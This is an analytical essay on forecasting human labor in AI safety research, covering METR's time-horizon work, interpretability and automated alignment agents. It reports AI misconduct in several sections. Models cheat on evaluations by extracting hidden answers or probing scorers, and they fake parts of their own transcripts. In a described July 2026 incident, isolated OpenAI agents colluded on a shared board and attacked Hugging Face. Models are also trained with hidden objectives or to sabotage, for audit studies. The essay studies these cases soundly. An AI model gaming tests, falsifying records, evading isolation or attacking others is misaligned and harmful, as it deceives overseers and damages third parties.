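| Yes | Yes | Yes | Old or renamed problem with new human tasks | Hours on new steps as new human tasks; extra hours on old steps as enlarged work |
| Yes | Yes | No | Old or renamed problem on which new steps replace old ones | Hours on new steps as new human tasks, minus the hours lost |
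| Yes | No | Yes | Old or renamed problem with enlarged work | Extra hours as enlarged work |
| Yes | No | No | At most a new name | No added hours |
| No | Yes | Yes | New problem with new human tasks | Hours on new steps as new human tasks; extra hours on old steps as enlarged work |
| No | Yes | No | New problem that takes its hours from other safety work | Hours on new steps as new human tasks, minus the hours lost elsewhere |
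| No | No | Yes | New problem that needs more of a familiar kind of work | Extra hours as enlarged work |
| No | No | No | New idea that adds no human work | No added hours |

The entries in the last column don't depend on the first question, so a renamed problem and a new one get the same treatment if their steps and hours change in the same way. The first question is still useful for testing whether new problems create more human work than renamed ones. With enough coded lines, a forecaster could compare the average number of added hours in the top and bottom halves of the table.

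Many lines will have new human tasks and enlarged work at the same time, so forecasters need to code the hours by step. Suppose people spend 1,000 hours a year on a line. After a capability jump, they spend 1,100 hours on the old steps and 500 on a new one. That adds 500 hours of new human tasks and 100 hours of enlarged work to the forecast. If agents instead take over part of the old steps and people's hours on them fall to 700, the new step still adds 500 hours, but the old steps lose 300, for a net gain of 200. A forecaster who recorded only the net gain would miss both the new skill that employers need and the 300 hours that existing staff have lost.

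### Coding the search for reward hacks

One research line a coder could sort this way is METR's search for reward hacks, in which a model earns its score without doing the work as intended. The coder could compare it with work from 2016, when Amodei, Olah and colleagues included reward hacking among five practical safety problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They imagined a cleaning robot, rewarded for seeing no mess, that switches off its own vision. That year OpenAI also described a real case, in which a program playing a boat-racing game circled, hitting the same targets, instead of finishing the race, a failure anyone watching the screen could see.

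Two careful coders could still disagree about this line.

| Question or step | First coder | Second coder |
|---|---|---|
| Was the problem stated before? | Yes: a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend | No: a model understands what the test is for and exploits a flaw in it anyway |
| Framing: deciding what counts as cheating | Same step | Same step |
| Building tests: writing success criteria that a program can check | Same step | Same step |
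| Running the model | Same step | Same step |
| Examining the runs | Same step, but longer | Different step, because the reviewer must follow software work |
| Judging whether a score should stand | Same step | Same step |
| Do total hours rise? | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome | Old problem with enlarged work | New problem with new human tasks |

On the first question, the first coder has the better case. The 2016 description is general enough to include a model that understands the test, and the name has not changed. The second coder's sentence adds what the model understands, which may well affect how researchers respond. But if every such addition made a problem new, each generation of models would bring a new set of problems by definition. The coders should agree on the sentence before either searches the literature, so that their findings don't influence the wording.

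The second coder is probably right that examining the runs is a new human task. METR's tasks include long pieces of software work, and a reviewer has to tell a legitimate shortcut from a cheat, which takes skill that watching a boat go in circles does not. The first coder could reply that researchers in 2016 also read code to find out why their programs misbehaved. A small trial could help settle this by having someone who had studied game-playing programs review runs that experts had already classified. If that person matched METR's reviewers after a day of instruction, the step would count as enlarged work, but if it took months, it would count as a new human task.

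To forecast how the next capability jump will affect review hours, a coder would need the hours people spent reviewing two recent models and the number of runs reviewed for each. METR did not exist in 2016 and now pays people to check each new model, but the field grew for many reasons over those ten years, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a capability jump. METR's estimate of one to two weeks per model can't supply the hours either, because it measures how long the whole process takes, not how much time people spend on review.

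On this evidence, the research line is best coded as an old problem with one new human task, examining the runs, and a rise in hours of unknown size. Neither coder originally gave this answer. If the hours did rise, both coders would add the same number to the total, but a training program would conclude from the first coder's answer that existing skills are enough and from the second's that it should teach a new one.

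Even a single team can classify the same title inconsistently. In the appendix to *New Frontiers*, Autor and colleagues reject "Mental health aide" as new work because "Psychiatric aide" was already in the index. Their 2026 paper gives "Mental health aide" as an example of new work from 1970, as does the Stone Center's summary. They may have had different editions in mind, but a reader can't tell which decision went into the count.

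A forecaster can at least measure how often coders disagree. Autor and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-4o label about 28,000 new titles by whether they were linked to technology, which was one of the study's simpler judgments. They then labeled 100 of the titles by hand and agreed with the model on 95. Safety research has far fewer lines, so two people could code all of them independently and publish both sets of answers. Where they disagree about a step, the forecaster can calculate the hours of new human tasks both ways and report the range.

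## Old problems that need more human work on more capable models

The claim that renamed problems can create more human work than new ones depends partly on whether old problems take more work as models improve. Three problems older than today's language models provide a test: measuring AI systems against human performance, interpretability, and systems that exploit a flawed objective. Records of human hours allow rough calculations for the first and third, but almost no such records exist for interpretability.

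### Timing people on longer tasks

AI researchers used to call this work measuring human-level performance, and one person could do it in a few days. In 2014 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy tested himself on ImageNet, a contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. He labeled 1,500 images at roughly one a minute, which took about 25 hours, and the right answer was missing from his five guesses 5.1% of the time. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2015) published the result in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, and developers could compare later programs with it without anyone repeating the test.

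Models that write software need a different yardstick, because the tasks that separate a strong model from a weak one now take people hours or days. METR started with 170 tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The contractors whom METR times on its tasks have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The cost rises in proportion to the length of the task:

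human hours = attempts per task × hours per attempt

Timing three people on a one-hour task takes 3 person-hours, and timing three on a 16-hour task takes 48. Failed attempts add to the total, since only successful ones enter the average. If half of all attempts at the 16-hour task fail after the full 16 hours, getting three successful times takes 96 person-hours.

The tasks also have to keep getting longer. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon of leading models had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown about sevenfold a year. If METR lengthened its tasks at the same rate, timing three people on the longest one would take more than 300 hours within a year, up from 48. In February, METR (2026) noted that the tasks behind its original estimates had mostly taken contractors eight hours or less, and that it would have to build more tasks.

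So far, METR hasn't paid for human timing on anything like that scale. Its January update raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the number of those with measured human times fell from six to five. METR estimated the times for the other 26. Timing three people on each would take at least 624 hours, or about a third of an FTE. That isn't much work for a research organization, so money may not be the only obstacle. METR would have to find experienced professionals willing to spend days on a test, and some of them would fail it.

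Estimates save human work but make the results less certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in the human times. The confidence intervals widened by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Someone who cares only about the trend therefore has little reason to pay for more timing, unless stronger contractors attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler thinks could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

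Timing people on longer tasks takes more labor, but the contractors do the same kind of work. For the longest tasks, though, most of the work that is needed is not being paid for.

Maintaining the tasks may have added paid hours. In January METR removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily cheat. METR doesn't say how long this took. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, list 11 contributors to the next update, in November, but not the time each spent.

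According to Newsroom America, the November update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks, such as designing new evaluations. Once METR has timed people on a task, it can reuse the result for every later model, but its researchers have to read and score the new designs that each model produces. This scoring is also a new task for people, because judging whether an evaluation would be useful takes different skills from writing success criteria for a program to check.

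### Scoring a model that cheats

Automatically scored tasks can also require more human judgment as models improve. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

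| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

How the runs are counted changes the estimate more than twentyfold. Counting them as failures underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model for a skill the task wasn't meant to test. Leaving them out removes all the data on several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

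AI systems already do some of the work of detecting cheating. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning that found many cases of cheating, but METR expected that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work. A year later, people still checked the flagged runs.

The statistical analysis needs more care too. METR (2026) explained in March that as models come to solve most of the tasks in the suite, the results depend more on how analysts process them. Correcting one modeling mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. It also said it lacked the capacity to measure every notable model, and by August it had published no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or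 GPT-5.5. This is further evidence that METR doesn't have enough people to do all the work it considers worthwhile.

METR has also begun to work inside the companies. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, it argued that a future model with fewer visible faults might only have learned to evade monitoring, and that investigators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to find out. Later in the year, according to Mother Jones, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If all four worked full time, that was 1,760 hours, or almost one FTE, for a single assessment. Anthropic has since said that it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, without specifying how many hours they will work there.

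According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence the researchers saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. Weighing it was a new human task, quite different from timing contractors. A strict coder might still assign these hours to another research line, since the assessment measured the pace of a company's research and not what a model can do.

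### Interpretability from image patches to language models

In the early 1990s, researchers were already trying to explain trained neural networks, and they called the work rule extraction. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) reviewed the methods. Networks were then small enough that researchers could hope to turn one into a list of if-then rules.

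One of the main techniques for interpreting language models comes from neuroscience. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images* (1996), Olshausen and Field wanted to explain why certain cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular places and angles. They had a program learn a set of small patterns so that it could rebuild each patch of a natural photograph from only a few of them. The patterns it learned looked much like the edges the cells respond to.

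This method, sparse coding, represents a piece of data *x* as a sum of patterns *d*, each multiplied by a weight *a*. It looks for the patterns and weights that make the following quantity as small as possible:

‖x − Σ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the data. The second penalizes the weights, so most of them end up at or near zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Olshausen and Field tried several penalties, including this one.

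In a language model, *x* is a list of numbers from inside the model as it processes a piece of text, and researchers call the patterns features. They look for features because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found features in small language models. Both groups applied a basic idea that was then 27 years old, using sparse autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn the patterns and calculate the weights.

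A person or an automated system then has to work out what each feature responds to. People can do this by reading passages in which the feature is active, but the number of features has grown along with the models. Anthropic extracted up to 34 million from Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). At one feature a minute, labeling them all would take a person about 567,000 hours, or 315 FTE for a year.

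Those jobs never appeared, because OpenAI had automated labeling a year earlier. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 read passages in which a neuron was active and propose an explanation. A model then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other passages, and explanations that gave more accurate predictions scored higher. They did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model. Only a little over 1,000 explanations scored 0.8 or more, so most of the labels were poor, but they were cheap. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million features with an open model would cost about $1,300. A forecaster who had expected more features to mean more human labelers would have overestimated labor demand, even though the features did need labels.

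Researchers then studied how features combine to produce a particular response, which the labels don't explain. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers drew graphs of the features involved in answering individual prompts. They grouped related features by hand, then tested their interpretation by suppressing or strengthening features to see whether the answer changed as expected. This gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In an accompanying article, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic said understanding a graph took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts with only tens of words.

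At three hours per prompt, a hundred prompts would take 300 hours, or a sixth of an FTE. Someone who had only labeled features would need substantial training to do this, so it is a new human task. Thousands of words would take far longer at the same rate, and Anthropic suggested that AI might have to help.

Anthropic was already testing AI agents on related work by July 2025. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, its researchers gave an agent tools, including some for interpretability, and had it look for a hidden goal they had trained into a model. The agent found the goal in 13% of runs, and in 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many runs.

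Researchers can also spend fewer hours on a method for reasons other than automation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in March 2025, after a simpler technique did better at detecting harmful requests. A forecaster who tracked only work on sparse autoencoders might have mistaken the drop in hours for automation.

The nearest figures for 2026 cover OpenAI's research in general. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between August and October, the company's agents completed an estimated 58% of analytical assignments and 43% of those that involved building research infrastructure. Assignments that looked finished could still contain mistakes that took people substantial work to correct. Interpretability involves both kinds of work, but these rates may not apply to it.

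The only labor data for interpretability are fragments like these. The field's history includes a clear example of an old research line creating a new task for people, but much more of the added work was work that machines did from the start. This history is not enough to establish that total paid hours rose because models became more capable.

### Investigating agents that exploit a flawed objective

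Before language models, researchers often called it specification gaming when a system exploited a flawed objective. The DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna began a public list of examples in 2018, some of which were already decades old. In 1994, Karl Sims bred virtual creatures for speed and got tall ones that simply fell over. As with OpenAI's boat race, anyone watching the screen could quickly see what had gone wrong.

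A much larger case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given them looked for other ways to get a passing score. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages on a shared board, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

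The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16, which is 144 hours between them at eight hours a day. They published their report on August 26, four weeks after they began. If all three worked full time throughout, the total was 480 hours, or a little over a quarter of an FTE. Neither figure includes the time of the OpenAI staff who answered their questions, collected data for them and carried out a separate investigation.

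Three people could not have read all the material in that time, since it consisted of more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. The investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and spent about $400,000 in free computing credits.

Suppose a person needs three hours per transcript, as in the earlier invented example of a laboratory checking for cheating. Reading all 1,300 would take 3,900 hours, or 24 people working full time for four weeks. At $100 an hour, they would cost $390,000, almost the same as the credits. So AI agents may not have been cheaper than people here, but they made it possible to finish within weeks without hiring and training two dozen readers.

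The investigators still had a lot of work to do themselves. They had to find out whether the record was complete, and went back to OpenAI twice, first to ask how it had assembled the data and then to work with a broader set of transcripts. Someone watching the boat race could trust the screen, but the investigators also had to consider whether the record was accurate, because agents had found ways to falsify parts of their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated contained such passages, all on a small scale.

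Supervising the AI agents took further judgment. The software that sorted messages by purpose was especially poor at telling apart attempts to trick the scorer and attempts to tamper with logs, so the investigators combined the two categories in one of their charts. The investigators also mistook the word "PHASEONE" in the messages for a stage of some project, and learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name.

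Reading these transcripts was the same kind of work as METR's usual review of suspicious runs, but on a larger scale, and agents did most of it. People also had to check whether agents had falsified the record and supervise unreliable AI readers. Both tasks were new, and neither arises when a person watches a simple program play a game.

Some of the hours arguably belong to a different research line. The investigators spent part of their time finding out how hundreds of agents divided up the work among themselves, which the old description of specification gaming doesn't cover. The report doesn't list those hours separately, so nobody can calculate how many would remain if a coder counted that part as a new problem.

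A single investigation also doesn't create a permanent job, since employing one full-time investigator would take almost four incidents a year at 480 hours each. More thorough investigations would take longer. METR says a full one could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Investigators would try to trace the behavior to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. Somebody would have to pay for this, and METR took no payment from OpenAI for its work on the Hugging Face incident.

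### Whether the cases were chosen to fit

A skeptic could object that anyone who looks for old problems with growing human work will find some. People now do less work on other old problems. Training a chatbot not to give harmful answers once required people to label many answers as harmful or harmless. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model without any human labels for harmfulness, using a model to judge the answers against a short list of written principles. If this had been one of the three cases, the set would have looked much less favorable to the claim.

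The sources add to the problem because most of the usable data on hours comes from METR, which is unusually open about how it works and studies the most capable models. A research line that people abandoned five years ago produces no progress reports, so the drop in hours spent on it is easy to miss.

Hours may also grow for reasons other than capability, such as a larger budget. TechRadar notes that OpenAI's 77% rise in documented safety and alignment work was the largest absolute increase among its research categories. This would fit the idea that old problems need more people as models improve, but OpenAI reports safety and alignment as one category, without separating old problems from new ones.

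Because of these objections, the three cases can't be used to estimate how often old problems create human work. The objections weaken the claim that old problems can create such work less, because that claim needs only one good example. The best example is the Hugging Face investigation, where people worked on steps that earlier cases of specification gaming had not required. The weakest is timing people on long tasks, because the need for it grew while the number of long tasks with measured times fell by one.

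To estimate how often old problems need more human work on more capable models, a forecaster would need a list of problems drawn up before the outcome was known. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave a short one in 2016: preventing reward hacking, avoiding harmful side effects, supervising systems when human feedback is expensive, exploring safely, and coping with conditions that differ from training. If human hours had risen with model capability on four of the five, a forecaster could reasonably expect the same of other old problems. If they had risen only on reward hacking, the Hugging Face investigation would look like an exception.

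## New problems that AI systems soon work on themselves

A conceptually new problem could create less human work than an old one if AI agents take it over soon after somebody states it. Something like this has happened to two problems from the past three years: how to train a strong AI model when the only teacher is a weaker one, and how to find an objective that a model has learned to hide. However, people still do part of the work on both, and agents have since made similar progress on some much older problems.

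### A weak teacher and a strong student

Developers usually train a model on answers that people can judge. If models become smarter than their supervisors, some of those judgments will be wrong, and nobody knows how much harm the errors will do. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed studying this problem in advance by using a small model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the smarter model.

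Later work, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), keeps their three steps. Researchers first train the small model on correct answers and measure its accuracy. The small model then labels new examples, and the researchers train the large model on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could have done. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

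PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student it trains is right 70% of the time, and the copy trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time. The student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the copy, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the student only matches its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that it matches the copy trained on correct answers.

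Parts of this problem are older than 2023. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* already asked how to supervise systems when human feedback is expensive, and statisticians have worked with unreliable labels for decades. But a coder using the three-question procedure could reasonably call the problem new, because the teacher is less capable than the student and the aim is to bring out abilities the teacher lacks.

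### Nine agents and 800 hours

Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and reported the results in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* in April 2026. Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task where models predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000 in computing and model use.

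If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours. At $150 an hour, the rate paid to researchers in another Anthropic study, their time was worth $16,800. The agents therefore cost about the same overall, but they worked seven times as many hours and were free to invent methods, while the two researchers only tuned old ones.

Each agent proposed ideas, ran experiments, posted its findings on a shared forum and sent its predictions to a server that returned a score. One method they found compares each of the teacher's labels with what the strong model already predicts when given several phrasings of the question, and uses the comparison to estimate how likely the label is to be wrong. It then trains the student on the resulting probabilities, uses the student's predictions to improve the estimates, and repeats. Wen and colleagues found such methods understandable and spent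 far less time checking them than they would have needed to propose them.

People did give the agents some direction, suggesting, for instance, that one use interpretability tools and that another give some training examples more weight. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, agents without these hints soon settled on similar ideas and recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers had. That was still well short of 0.97. The agents did worse when people prescribed a fixed workflow.

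The methods worked unevenly on other tasks. The best one had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, where the human baseline was about half as high. The second-best reached 0.75 in mathematics but worsened performance in coding. The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and it gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical post identifies it as the label-correcting method above, which had a PGR of only 0.78. How the best method would perform at that scale is therefore unknown.

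The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the strong model to choose it instead of using the teacher. Others worked out the hidden correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught and patched the tests, but the agents found new tricks.

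People still had to build tests without easy shortcuts, choose starting points, look for cheating, and try the results on a production model. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to shift from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations. They may be right about problems like this one, but Anthropic acknowledges that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems have no single objective measure of success.

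### Searching for a hidden objective

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has aims or habits its developers did not intend. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers published a test of whether audits work, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was the motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes and asking for tips. Four teams of people looked for the objective, and three found it.

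Four months later, in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic's researchers had agents play the same game. The agents won less than half the time, even when they pooled the findings of many runs. Single agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. The success rate may also be inflated, because the researchers had developed the agents on this game. So the agents took up the work quickly but do not appear to have matched the human teams, although there were only four teams to compare them with.

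Agents were useful here partly because expert auditors are scarce and a person who has played such a game once knows the answer. Comparing auditing tools takes many attempts from the same starting point. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior and had an agent audit each one 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 audits. If a person took an hour for each, the study would need about 6.5 FTE for a year, and nobody could repeat an audit without already knowing the answer. These audits probably displaced nobody, since a human version of the study would have been impractical.

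With ordinary chat alone, the agent included the right behavior among its ten guesses in 35.5% of audits, and its best tool raised this to 58.0%. The gains came mostly from models trained on documents describing their behavior, and largely disappeared on models trained on examples of the behavior and then trained harder not to confess. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger model might do better.

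Access to training data also helped the agents. In the original game, their most useful tools helped them trace the odd habits back to the data that had caused them, but investigators might not find that data in a real case. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a trial without it. The auditor, an AI agent according to Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, won less than 3% of the time with older tools and 12 to 15% with a new tool that translates a model's internal numbers into sentences. A year after agents took up this problem, they still failed most of the time under these more realistic conditions.

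Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) show in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* what people still do in an audit. They prepared five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations with the models, plus scores and a summary. On its own, the agent exposed only one saboteur. A human researcher then read some of the highest-scoring transcripts and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

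The agent had scored nearly all the individual transcripts correctly, but it lost the evidence when it combined thousands of them. A person would have needed 350 hours to read every transcript at ten minutes each. Agents did nearly all of the reading, and a person decided what it meant. A real audit would probably take more than two hours, because these saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

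Agents have a similar weakness when they investigate incidents. *How good are slop vestigators* gave twelve models the logs of a wiki where OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for one another, and compared the models' reports with one written by human investigators. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 51.5% on average. GPT-6 Astra scored 38.4%, partly because it left facts it had discovered out of its report. Its coverage of the human findings rose by six percentage points when it could write a longer report. The models worked from a fixed set of logs, whereas the people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to find out whether their records were complete.

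People also choose what to audit. In other work from 2026, Anthropic's researchers thought up scenarios in which a model might misbehave, ran them with the automated auditing tool Petri, and reviewed the results by hand.

### Ten failures and 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) compared agents with a much larger group of people. It covered ten ways in which models misbehave, including flattering users, deceiving them and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tested them on a small model and built on the ones that worked. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

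Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop a method. For all seven failures, the agents found a method that scored higher than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Inference, the charge for running the model, cost about $4 an hour per agent, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. If 6.4 hours means clock time for all five agents, passing the best human idea cost $128 in inference, excluding the GPUs, while a human idea that took the full eight hours cost $1,200.

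This scoring system put people at a serious disadvantage because they could not test and revise their ideas. For each of three to five benchmarks, Chen and colleagues calculated the fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that a method closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which is zero if any fraction is zero. An idea that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero, although its ordinary average is 0.33. An agent would see this score and try again. At least one human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities on only four of the seven failures, and the agents needed 8.6 hours on those four.

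The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If all 150 methods had a true score of 0.20, and random measurement error had a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest measured score would be about 0.33 on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also tested the agents' leading methods on benchmarks that the agents had never seen. The methods beat the untrained model on all ten failures, so luck can't explain the whole result, but that test doesn't show how much better the agents were than the people.

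The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals. In a separate trial, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released. This is stronger evidence than Wen and colleagues had that agents' methods can work on a production model, though the agents optimized against the same kind of audit that was used to score the model.

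Human guidance made little difference in Chen and colleagues' study. The 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as the 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Wen and colleagues had found that different starting points helped a great deal, but they used vague hints rather than specific proposals like Chen's. The agents in both of Chen's groups had also read the same survey of human research, so none of them worked without human ideas.

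In one part of the study, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as novel. The winning method's novelty score for flattery rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. The more novel method did worse in the Petri audit for flattery, but a similar change did much better for power seeking. Agents can apparently produce ideas on request that another AI system rates as unusual, but those ideas are not reliably better.

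Many of the ten failures are old problems. Reward hacking was on the 2016 list, and by 2004 economists had measured bias against job applicants with Black-sounding names. The agents improved on all ten, old and new. The study therefore shows that agents can automate work with a measurable result, but not that new problems create less human work.

People also supplied and validated the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues point out that a failure that has only just appeared in the most advanced models may have no benchmark, which leaves the agents with nothing to optimize. The newest problems may therefore need people most at the start.

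Agents can also do some of the early work on a new problem. In 2025, one of Anthropic's auditing agents built tests for behaviors that researchers had described to it, and in 88% of its runs the test distinguished models with the behavior from models without it. By contrast, METR's staff said that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful. The tasks differed, since Anthropic's researchers had already decided what to test for.

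### Two papers that agents failed to write

Agents did much worse on research questions that came without a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far researchers can control them. The other was how to detect when the tables given to a model no longer resemble the data it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and GPU time. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

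They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing machines that kept crashing. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. People stepped in only to repair a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

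The agents had trouble deciding what the experiments showed and what to do next. They began with hypotheses much like the authors' own, then dropped them after small tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried six of its own measures and concluded that nothing inside the model would help to detect changed data, a conclusion that Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed it, called "a huge leap". AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections while the agents were working, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

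Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. More capable models have come out since, so the result describes AI systems as of mid-2026.

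A laboratory that employed people mainly to build and run experiments like these could have used agents for most of their working hours. It would still have needed someone to choose suitable data, recognize when a negative result was too weak to support a conclusion, and tell the agents to start again.

### The time from statement to automation

Measuring the time from when a problem is first stated to when it is first automated seems an obvious way to compare new problems with old ones. A problem counts as automated here from the first published case in which agents carried out most of the research steps with some success, even if people still chose the problem and checked the answers.

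| Problem | First statement | First automation | Interval | Human tasks left or created |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a strong model with a weak teacher | December 2023 | April 2026 | 28 months | Building tests without shortcuts, choosing starting points, catching cheating, trying methods on production models |
| Finding a hidden objective | March 2025, as a test with a known answer | July 2025 | 4 months | Inventing scenarios, reading the most suspicious transcripts, judging each model |
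| Reducing reward hacking, one of the ten failures | 2016 or earlier | August 2026 | At least 10 years | Choosing and validating benchmarks, refining the agents' methods |
| Detecting changed data, one of the two rejected papers | 2016 or earlier | Not by mid-2026 | At least 10 years so far | Choosing data, judging evidence, deciding when to start again |

The much shorter intervals for new problems are misleading, because agents that could do this kind of research appeared only in 2025 and 2026, so every completed interval ends at about the same time. A problem from 2016 has an interval of ten years, while one from December 2023 can't have an interval much longer than three, even if agents find both equally easy. A fairer comparison would take all the problems people were working on in January 2026, old and new, and record which ones agents had taken over a year later.

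The starting dates are also debatable. In 2019, *Risks from Learned Optimization* described models that might hide their real objectives during training. Counted from then, the interval for hidden objectives is about six years instead of four months. If the weak-teacher problem dates from the 2016 question about expensive human feedback, its interval grows from 28 months to almost ten years.

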